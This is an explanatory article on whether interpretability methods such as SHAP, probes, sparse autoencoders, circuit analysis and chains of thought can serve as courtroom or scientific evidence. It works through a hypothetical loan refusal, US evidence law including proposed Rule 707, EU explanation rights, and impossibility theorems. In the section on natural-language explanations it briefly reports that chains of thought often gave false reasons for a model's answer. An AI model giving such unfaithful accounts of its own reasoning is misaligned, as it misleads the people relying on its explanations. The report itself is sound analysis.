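# How reliable are interpretability methods as legal or scientific evidence? Error rates, reproducibility and adversarial testing

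## What interpretability methods claim and what it means for a claim to be reliable

An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained AI model and returns a statement about why the model gave a particular output, or about how it computes its outputs in general. This statement, called an explanation, may be a ranking of inputs, a label for an internal pattern, a diagram of components or a sentence in English. Researchers developed most of these methods to study and debug models, but other people now want to use them too. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons that a lender must give a refused applicant, and the company later filed a patent application for it (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Once a lender relies on an explanation to meet a legal duty,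 or a scientist uses one to support an argument, somebody may dispute it, so it matters exactly what the explanation asserts and how often assertions of that kind are false.

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. The input can be the pixels of a picture, an encoded text or the fields of a form. It passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a large stock of examples. The last layer produces the output, and the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for a particular input are called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read every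 weight and activation, but none of them is labelled. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

In a hypothetical case, a bank has adapted a language model to read loan applications and score the risk of default, and it refuses anyone whose score is too high. One refused applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation (most of the available credit is in use), a past delinquency (missed payments) and several recent inquiries from other lenders. Shanklin and colleagues supply figures for such a case in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up. Delinquency raises the score by 3 and inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short history and high utilisation together raise it by 4, but only when both are present. The applicant's score is therefore 9.5 higher than that of someone with none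 of these features. We also assume that income makes no difference to this applicant's score.

### Five families of method

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its share in one output. Well-known examples are SHAP, LIME and saliency maps. The Wells Fargo procedure uses a method related to SHAP, which starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values, and records how much the score changes each time. It does this in every possible order and averages the results. The joint effect of 4 between history and utilisation is counted towards whichever is switched second. Each is second in half of the orders, so each is assigned 2 of the joint effect on average.

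| Factor | Attribution score | Fall in the applicant's score if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Income | 0 | 0 |

The statement about the applicant is then that delinquency contributed most to this refusal and inquiries came second. It describes only the network's inputs and output, not how the network got from one to the other.

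A probe works on the activations instead. An analyst records the activations for many applications, labels each application with some property, such as the applicant's sex, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from the activations. The bank's form may not ask for sex, but names and occupations give hints. The result might read: "The activations in layer 12 encode the applicant's sex; a probe predicts it correctly for 94 per cent of new applicants." This does not show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the proper conclusions from a probe and "the model uses P" among the improper ones. To test for use, an analyst can delete from the activations the direction that the probe found and see whether the decisions change. If they do, that is evidence of use, although the deletion may also have damaged other information. If they do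 not, the model may still use the information, because the network may also hold it elsewhere.

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations through a very wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. The few units that remain active are called "features", and a person or another model labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a well-known 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's most powerful autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, with Claude itself doing the interpreting. For the loan applicant, the method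 might yield the claim "A feature that we label 'missed payments' was strongly active on this application." This claim asserts that a pattern of numbers was present and that the pattern stands for missed payments. The second assertion is less secure, because a feature can respond to more than its label suggests. For example, the study's most famous feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responds to other bridges.

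Circuit discovery tries to identify the components of a network that cause a behaviour. The analyst runs the network on the application with the delinquency and on the same application without it, then copies one component's activations from the second run into the first. If the score moves towards approval, that component carries information that matters to the refusal. Repeating this for many components leaves a small set of components and connections, called a circuit. The analyst might then claim that six components carry the delinquency record to the score. The claim is that these components are necessary, meaning the record's effect disappears when they are switched off, and sufficient, meaning the effect remains when only they are kept. Small circuits seldom meet both conditions in practice, and Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance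 in the behaviour.

The fifth family of methods produces explanations in ordinary sentences. A language model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards. A second model, called an activation verbaliser, may instead turn the first model's activations into text. The applicant might read, "The application was refused because of missed payments." A customer or a juror can follow this more easily than the output of any method above. But the sentence is also a model's output, and nothing guarantees that it describes the calculation that produced the refusal. Chalmers cites experiments in which chains of thought often gave false reasons for an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, some verbalisers reconstruct the original input and infer a likely explanation from it, without decoding anything of interest from the activations.

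### What an explanation may be offered to prove

Even if the attribution is accurate, and recent inquiries did add 2.5 to the applicant's score, the bank cannot use it to show that the refusal was right. The attribution describes how the model produced the score, and the model may be wrong about whether the applicant would have repaid. An explanation is at most indirect evidence of whether a decision is correct. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who consults an explanation to see whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. This can raise or lower confidence in the diagnosis if the explanation is accurate and the clinician knows which evidence is relevant. It cannot replace checking the diagnosis against what the patient turns out to have.

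The attribution does support a claim about how the model behaved, and lending law already requires such claims. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a creditor who refuses an applicant must state the principal reasons. The official interpretation requires those reasons to describe "the factors actually considered or scored". In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew two circulars that applied this duty to complex algorithms. A final rule of 2026 removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results. Neither change removed the duty to give reasons or the ban on treating applicants differently on prohibited grounds. A dispute over that ban may well depend on what information a model used, so it matters in practice that a probe shows only what the model encoded.

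A claim about behaviour may concern discrimination, a defect, knowledge or motive. In the case of a defect, a developer may want to show that a wrong prediction came from a spurious feature of the data. Claims about knowledge concern what information the model had available, and a probe may be the right instrument for testing them. Motive is harder to establish. Chalmers distinguishes between a system believing that members of some group are often denied loans and having this as a goal. An active feature labelled with the group's name is consistent with either.

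Scientists also want to use explanations of models as evidence about the world. A network trained on a hard task such as chess or Go may find solutions that its developers did not foresee, and Barez and colleagues see interpretability as a way to learn from such a model as well as to audit it. In the lending case, the claim would be that people with many recent inquiries default more often. The attribution of 2.5 shows that the model treats inquiries as a bad sign, but it does not establish that claim. The model may have absorbed a quirk of the bank's records, which contain repayment histories only for people to whom the bank once lent. Testing the pattern would require data on new borrowers, which would then provide most of the evidence. The probe result, by contrast, is decent evidence about the world. It indicates that loan applications reveal the applicant's sex, even if the model ignores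 that information entirely.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats explanations as statistical estimates, calls a shift from one of these claims to another a mismatch between estimand and claim, because the analyst measured one quantity and drew a conclusion about a different one. Collecting more data does not fix this mismatch. The paper distinguishes it from estimation error, where the answer varies with the sample or the random seed; misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly; and non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

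### Consistent, faithful, and right how often

Lawyers and statisticians mean different things when they call an explanation reliable. To a statistician, a reliable measurement is a consistent one. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter in the manual that US federal judges consult on scientific evidence, treats the reliability and validity of a measurement process as separate questions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the source of the factors federal judges use to assess scientific testimony, the Supreme Court acknowledged this distinction in a footnote but set it aside, because its own concern was "evidentiary reliability--that is, trustworthiness" (reprinted in *Daubert Footnotes*). So an expert who testifies that a method is highly reliable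 because it gave the same ranking on 99 runs out of 100 may be right in the statistical sense but mislead the court into thinking the ranking is trustworthy.

Consistency comes in several grades. A method is repeatable if the same analyst, with the same model, data and settings, gets the same explanation twice. It is reproducible if a different analyst answering the same question also gets that explanation. Stability is broader. A method is stable if its explanation stays the same when the data, random seed or settings change in ways that should not matter. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring stability by comparing results across seeds, reasonable settings and paraphrases of the same input. If the bank's explanation changes when the file reads "missed two payments" instead of "two missed payments", the method is unstable.

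None of these properties requires the explanation to be true. A method that answered "income" for every applicant of every bank would give all analysts the same result, whatever the seed or paraphrase. It would also score zero, the best possible score, on max-sensitivity, a standard measure of the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Yet it would be wrong about the refused applicant, whose income played no part in the decision. This example is artificial, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that naively minimising sensitivity "would yield a constant and trivial explanation".

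The missing property is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model really computes. It is not the same as plausibility, which is a matter of whether the explanation convinces a reader. For feature attribution, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposed a measure that has since become standard, in the judgement of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026):

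infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f(x) is the model's score for the input x, I is a change to the input, and φ is the list of attribution scores. The term φ·I is the change in score that the explanation predicts, and the bracketed term is the actual change. In the lending case, I corrects one factor at a time, and the five corrections are weighted equally. The attribution in the table is off by 2 on both credit history and utilisation and exact on the rest, so its infidelity is (2² + 2²)/5, or 1.6. "Income, always" has an infidelity of 27.5 if it assigns the whole 9.5 to income.

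Instability, however, is evidence against an explanation. If an explanation changes much more than the model's output does across nearby inputs, it must be inaccurate for some of them, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* gives a lower bound on the error. Failing a stability test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. Averaging an unstable explanation over neighbouring inputs is not a safe way to repair it. Under certain conditions averaging does not increase infidelity, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* notes that it can also reduce faithfulness drastically.

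Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose the bank may name two reasons. Its notice names delinquency and inquiries, the top two in the table, and a rival notice names delinquency and short credit history. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named factors are removed, and a larger fall is better. Removing delinquency and inquiries lowers the score by 5.5. Removing delinquency and short history lowers it by 7, because this also removes the joint effect of short history and utilisation, so the rival notice ranks higher. Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the named factors are kept, and more is better. Delinquency and inquiries preserve 5.5 of the original 9.5, while delinquency and short history preserve only 3, so the bank's notice ranks higher. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness,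 sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the others' rankings in this way.

They argue that the measures capture different quantities. "These were the reasons" can mean that the refusal depended on the named factors, or that those factors were enough to produce it. The list doesn't settle which meaning applies, so the purpose of the explanation has to. If a notice is meant to help applicants spot mistakes in their records, there is some reason to mention utilisation, because correcting a misreported figure there would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the top two factors would. Anyone who relies on a "faithful" explanation in a dispute therefore needs to state which claim it is faithful to and which changes to the input were used to test that claim.

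Once the claim is fixed, a method's error rate is how often that claim is wrong on cases with a known answer. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as reliance on income in a model that ignores it. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. The two need separate figures. Suppose that income decides 95 out of 100 refusals. A method that always names income as the deciding factor is then right 95 per cent of the time. It never misses a case in which income was decisive, so its false negative rate is zero. But it is wrong about all five of the other applicants, who have the best grounds for complaint, so its false positive rate is 100 per cent.

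Measuring a method's error rate requires cases where the correct answer is already known. Nobody knows why the bank's model refused the applicant, which is why the method is needed. The error rate therefore has to come from other models or other cases, where someone built in or established the answer beforehand, and its usefulness to the applicant depends on how closely those cases resemble the bank's.

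## What courts require of a technical method

Suppose the refused applicant sues the bank in a US federal court, and her expert wants to tell the jury that recent inquiries added 2.5 to her score. The judge first decides whether the jury may hear this testimony. It is admissible if the judge finds that the method is sound enough and was applied soundly enough. Lawyers then call the method reliable, but it can still be wrong fairly often, and the jurors remain free to disbelieve the expert.

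### From Frye to the 2023 amendment

For most of the twentieth century, American judges asked whether other specialists accepted a method. This test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man on trial for murder wanted to call an expert who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and believed he was telling the truth. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the trial judge's refusal because the technique had not yet gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Several states, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still use a version of this test. The test spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it excludes sound methods that are new and admits weak ones that a whole profession has come to accept.

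In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the Frye test in federal courts, and that judges must examine an expert's reasoning for themselves. Two families had blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, laboratory work and an unpublished reanalysis of data on human patients, and the lower courts excluded them under Frye. The Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. The testimony must also "fit" the case by bearing on a fact in dispute. The Court called the inquiry flexible and said its list was not a definitive checklist.

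*Daubert* required judges to focus on methods rather than conclusions. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) also let them consider how well the data supported the conclusions. An electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and the plaintiff's experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. Extrapolating from animals to people can be respectable science, but the Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the "analytical gap between the data and the opinion" is too great. It also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can rule in opposite ways on the same method and an appeals court can uphold both.

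*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty from scientists to every kind of expert. A minivan's tyre had failed and a passenger had died. The family's expert inspected the tyre by sight and touch, and reasoned that a defect must have caused the failure unless he found at least two of four signs that the owner had misused it. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because the trial judge had reason to doubt that he could draw this conclusion about this particular tyre, which was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. It did not reject inspection by sight and touch in general. Judges can use the Daubert factors that are reasonable measures of reliability in a given case, and can leave out the rest.

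Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, now combines these rulings. The side offering the expert must show the court that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The rule's text has stated this burden of proof only since 2023. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the burden was added because many courts had treated these requirements as questions about how much weight the jury should give the testimony, when they were conditions for admitting it.

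The committee wrote in its official note to the 2023 amendment that a judge considering forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. An error rate is one factor among several, and a judge may admit an expert's testimony without one. "More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, and doesn't mean that the method must be right more than half the time. Neither the rule nor the note sets a maximum error rate.

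### An attribution and a circuit before the judge

The applicant's expert can satisfy the testing factor more easily than many forensic witnesses if she can experiment on the model. If she corrects only the inquiries, the score falls by 2.5, as the attribution predicts. If she corrects only the short credit history, the score falls by 4, although the attribution gives it only 2. The bank's lawyer will ask about that difference. The expert can reasonably answer that the method splits the joint effect of short history and high utilisation between the two, but she thereby concedes that an attribution score does not always predict what one correction would do.

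An expert who has identified a circuit can also test whether its components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. But circuits usually explain only part of a behaviour, so the other side can argue that something outside the circuit produced the output in dispute. That objection is fair under Kumho Tire, which requires the judge to consider how the technique was applied in the case as well as the technique itself.

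Standards are harder to establish for the attribution, because its result depends on which reference applicant the expert chooses. So far, the reference applicant had none of the refused applicant's problems. Suppose the expert instead picks an approved applicant who also had high utilisation. This choice is just as defensible, because utilisation alone adds nothing to the score. Switching the short history now triggers the whole joint effect, so short history gets an attribution of 4 and utilisation gets 0. Delinquency stays at 3 and inquiries at 2.5. The main reason for the refusal has changed from delinquency to short credit history, although the model and the refused applicant are the same and the arithmetic is correct both times.

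Lending law does not settle which reference to use. For ordinary credit scoring, the official interpretation of Regulation B lets a lender compare the applicant with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants, and it accepts other methods that give similar results. This flexibility makes sense for a notice to a customer, but in court it lets each side's expert pick the reference that suits the client, and a judge who asks what standard controls the technique will not get a single answer.

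Peer review supports a method more than it supports an expert's testimony based on that method. An expert can cite many published papers on feature attribution and circuits, but the same literature includes the proof by Shanklin and colleagues that accepted measures of faithfulness can produce opposite rankings. No reviewer will have examined the expert's own code, settings and choice of reference applicant.

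In a Frye state, the only test is general acceptance, and whether a method passes depends on the claim it is used to support. Many analysts use SHAP, and its arithmetic is undisputed, but that doesn't mean they accept a SHAP ranking as proof of the reasons for a decision. Similarly, an expert who uses a probe can cite general acceptance for the claim that a model's activations encode a property, but not for the claim that the model uses it.

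The remaining factor is the error rate. Testers can measure it for fingerprint examiners by giving them prints whose source is known, but nobody can test the method this way on the bank's refusals, because their true causes are unknown. The expert will have to use an error rate measured on other models and argue that those models resemble the bank's. If the jury has to decide whether income affected the refusal, it most needs to know the false positive rate.

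A careful judge would probably let her testify that, compared with a stated reference applicant, correcting the inquiries lowers the model's score by 2.5, since the bank's expert can repeat the calculation. The judge would have good reason to exclude the opinion that the bank refused the applicant because she is a woman if the only support is a probe that predicts sex from the activations. That is the analytical gap described in Joiner, and a more accurate probe would not close it. The burden also falls on whoever offers the explanation, so a missing error rate hurts the applicant if she relies on the attribution and the bank if it uses the same attribution to show that its notice was truthful.

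### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses and does not clearly apply when a party offers a program's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who only "pressed the button" and could not explain the software. In 2025 the committee proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases. Under the text printed in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), "machine-generated evidence" would have to meet Rule 702's standards if it would fall under that rule when a witness testified to it. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Comments closed in February 2026.

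The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, which Furman describes as "mixed, but helpful". A few commentators thought the rule premature because there was not yet a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied, in effect, that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

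Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, objected that it covers technologies that are not AI, and argued that the rule would probably encourage the unreliable evidence it was meant to keep out. This worry has some force, since lawyers could read a rule that sets conditions for AI evidence without an expert as permission to try offering it. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), others feared too much satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the evidence that displace the case itself.

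Another argument against the rule is that it is redundant, because Rule 701 already stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on technical knowledge, and Rule 901(b)(9) already provides for evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responds that Rule 901 concerns authenticity, which has a much lower threshold than reliability. Some critics wanted more regulation. A submission quoted in the committee's January hearing packet called for a custom-made rule, so that readers would not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into terms that fit models and algorithms.

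The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also creates a presumption that the party offering the evidence must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though the judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The change of term may narrow the rule less than critics hoped, because the draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That arguably includes an old-fashioned credit scorecard. An activation verbaliser, which is itself a language model, would almost certainly count, but it is unclear whether a program that only calculates attribution scores would.

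In the draft note, the committee lists factors a judge would usually consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. Others are whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system, and whether the opponent has received enough information about "how and why the process works". These factors are more specific than the Daubert factors, and most would also be sensible to consider for an interpretability method.

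The note also covers systems that nobody can explain. The committee attributes the difficulty to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is a loose description of training. If the process cannot be explained, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this problem if an expert describes how the machine was trained and the party establishes, for example through validation studies, that the machine has a low error rate.

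How much an expert must explain is unclear. She can always describe the data, the layers and the training procedure, and if that were enough, no neural network would count as inexplicable. If the judge wants to know why the model gave a particular applicant a particular score, the expert needs an interpretability method. Her testimony about that method falls under Rule 702, so the party offering it must show that the method is reliable, preferably with an error rate. A party that relies on such an explanation therefore still needs validation studies, and they must test the method that produced the explanation.

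When the dispute is about whether the model's output is correct, the model can be validated without interpretability. If the bank checked the model's predictions against what happened to 1,000 later borrowers and found 50 mistakes, the 5 per cent error rate would be useful evidence about those predictions. The bank would still have to address the note's point about representative data, because all 1,000 people had received loans and the applicant had not. Interpretability can help test whether the result applies elsewhere. For example, if circuit analysis reveals that the score depends on a field that another branch of the bank fills in differently, the validation result may not carry over to that branch.

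The model's 5 per cent error rate is almost no help in a dispute about why it refused someone, because a model can predict repayment correctly for 95 borrowers in 100 and use their sex to do it. A party that relies on validation to support a claim about the model's reasons must validate the interpretability method on models whose reasons are known. The main obstacle is then the requirement of "sufficiently similar" circumstances, since a small model built to decide for a known reason may behave quite differently from the bank's.

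Rule 707 is not in force. In May the committee agreed that the revised version would need a new round of public comment, but decided to wait until technologists and lawyers had examined the draft at the autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest. The symposium was set for 15 October 2026 in Boston, partly to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It has not produced a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. The parent committee, which must approve any new draft for publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according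 to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

### Treating the output as hearsay

In the abstract printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead to fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule bars statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true, but it covers only statements by persons. Bellin argues that the existing rules mostly work, because they already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, and that the trouble comes from witnesses who are not experts. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, although the hearsay rule would generally keep out the same statement if a neighbour had made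 it to the officer. Under Bellin's proposal, courts would use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

Furman's committee had thought hearsay a poor model because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal does not depend on cross-examination, because hearsay law also admits many statements whose makers never appear in court. The proposal would change little for an expert who testifies from an attribution or a circuit, because Rule 702 would still govern her testimony and Rule 703 already lets experts rely on hearsay if others in the field reasonably would.

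The proposal matters more for explanations in ordinary sentences, such as a chain of thought that reads "refused because of missed payments". If the bank's clerk read that out in court, it would be hearsay and would need an exception. One exception covers records that a business keeps routinely, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy, so a bank's log of every chain of thought might qualify. Another part of hearsay law lets a party use statements by an opponent's employees about their work without proving that they are reliable. If courts treated the model like an employee, the applicant might be able to use the same sentence against the bank. These provisions make sense for people, who usually know something about their own reasons and the records they keep, but meeting them would not show that a model's sentence matches the calculation behind its output.

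### European rights to an explanation

European Union law has no general counterpart to Rule 702, and national courts weigh expert evidence under their own procedures. But EU law gives people rights to obtain explanations, and those explanations may later become evidence.

The leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested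 that telling people how far different data about them would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company pleads trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, much as US lending law calls for the factors "actually considered or scored". Neither provides a way to measure faithfulness or sets a tolerable level of error. The Court's suggestion favours explanations that give the effect of correcting one factor at a time. For the loan applicant, that means reporting the effect of correcting high utilisation, which is 4, rather than its attribution score of 2. A company could check such a statement by changing the data and running the model again. But a list of single corrections leaves out how factors combine, so it can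 be correct and still incomplete.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses an AI system. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the provisions that classify a system as high-risk, which would make the right's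 practical effect uncertain. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but this duty concerns their outputs. Article 86 sets no accuracy requirement for the explanation, which could therefore be false even if it is clear and meaningful to its reader.

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and will apply to products sold after that date. It covers injury and damage to property, but not harms such as a refused loan. If a diagnostic program harms a patient, for example, and the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court will presume that the product was defective.

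Disclosure may not help a patient who cannot understand a neural network. The directive therefore requires courts to presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. One recital gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A claim can thus succeed without an explanation that could meet the US standard in Rule 702. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and may well offer a circuit or an attribution to show that the alleged defect played no part in the harm. The directive sets no standard of accuracy for that explanation, so the national judge has to decide how much weight to give it.

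## What mathematics shows about whether an explanation can be trusted

Suppose a bank's model refuses (outputs 1) any applicant who has a bankruptcy on file (A) or a fraud alert (B), and one applicant has both. Three analysts measure how much each factor contributed to the refusal.

The first analyst removes one factor at a time. Without the bankruptcy, the fraud alert still triggers a refusal, so the output stays at 1 and the bankruptcy's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The alert's contribution is 0 for the same reason. The second analyst starts from an applicant with neither factor and adds one alone. Either factor raises the output from 0 to 1, so each scores 1. The third calculates Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, by averaging each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be added. The factor added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each comes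 first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5.

| Calculation | Bankruptcy | Fraud alert | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor, keep the other | 0 | 0 | Did the refusal depend on this factor? |
| Add one factor alone | 1 | 1 | Is this factor enough for a refusal? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | What is this factor's share if the factors divide the refusal between them? |

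All three calculations are correct. If the bankruptcy record turns out to be false, the bank can cite the values of 0 to argue that the mistake made no difference, and the applicant can cite the values of 1 to argue that the mistake was enough to get the application rejected. More tests of the model would not settle the dispute, because the two sides already agree about everything the model does.

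If the bank instead refuses only people who have both factors, the Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5. The numbers in the first two rows of the table swap, however, because removing either factor now changes the outcome and adding either alone does nothing. An applicant who sees only the Shapley values therefore cannot tell whether clearing the bankruptcy would lead to approval, which it would under this "and" rule but not under the "or" rule.

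Researchers who look for circuits inside networks face the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two ways of copying activations between a normal run and a run on an altered input. Copying altered activations into the normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, and copying normal activations into the altered run shows which are enough to restore it. If either of two components is enough on its own (an "or"), disrupting one has no effect, so only the second test finds them. Only the first test finds two components that are both required (an "and"). Real language models contain structures like an "or". When researchers disable certain attention heads, which are components that move information between words, backup heads make up for part of the loss, about 70 per cent in one study the paper cites.

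*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that a step-by-step search with the restoring test may keep only one half of an "and", and that the order of testing determines which half. Running both tests helps. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), connections that only the breaking test finds belong to an "and", and those that only the restoring test finds belong to an "or".

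### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a similar loss of information affects every attribution method with two common properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a chosen baseline, such as a reference applicant:

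sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The attribution for the refused applicant with the delinquency has this property, since 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 9.5. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use a single input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

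The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output changes when one input moves slightly from its present value. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave either way inside that range and to follow simple lines made of straight segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models do not, and attributions give the right answer for them.

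A small example shows why the theorem holds. Two lenders score risk on income alone. Both models give a risk score of 2 to an applicant who earns 30,000 and 1 to the reference applicant, who earns 60,000. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at 2 − 1 = 1 in both. In one model the score falls steadily as income rises, while in the other it rises until income reaches 35,000, perhaps because of a quirk in the training data, and then falls. Earning another 2,000 would lower the applicant's score with the first lender and raise it with the second, even though the attribution is 1 in both. The proof generalises this by showing that, whatever a model does near the applicant's income, one can change its curve at incomes further away to give the attribution any value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

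"No better than random guessing" refers here to the user's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that the user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the user correctly rules it out when the model has the alternative. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. The theorem states that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, however the user reads the attribution. A user can reach this limit without looking at the attribution, either by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both, or by always giving the same answer, which gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it does not mean that SHAP misleads people about half of all real models.

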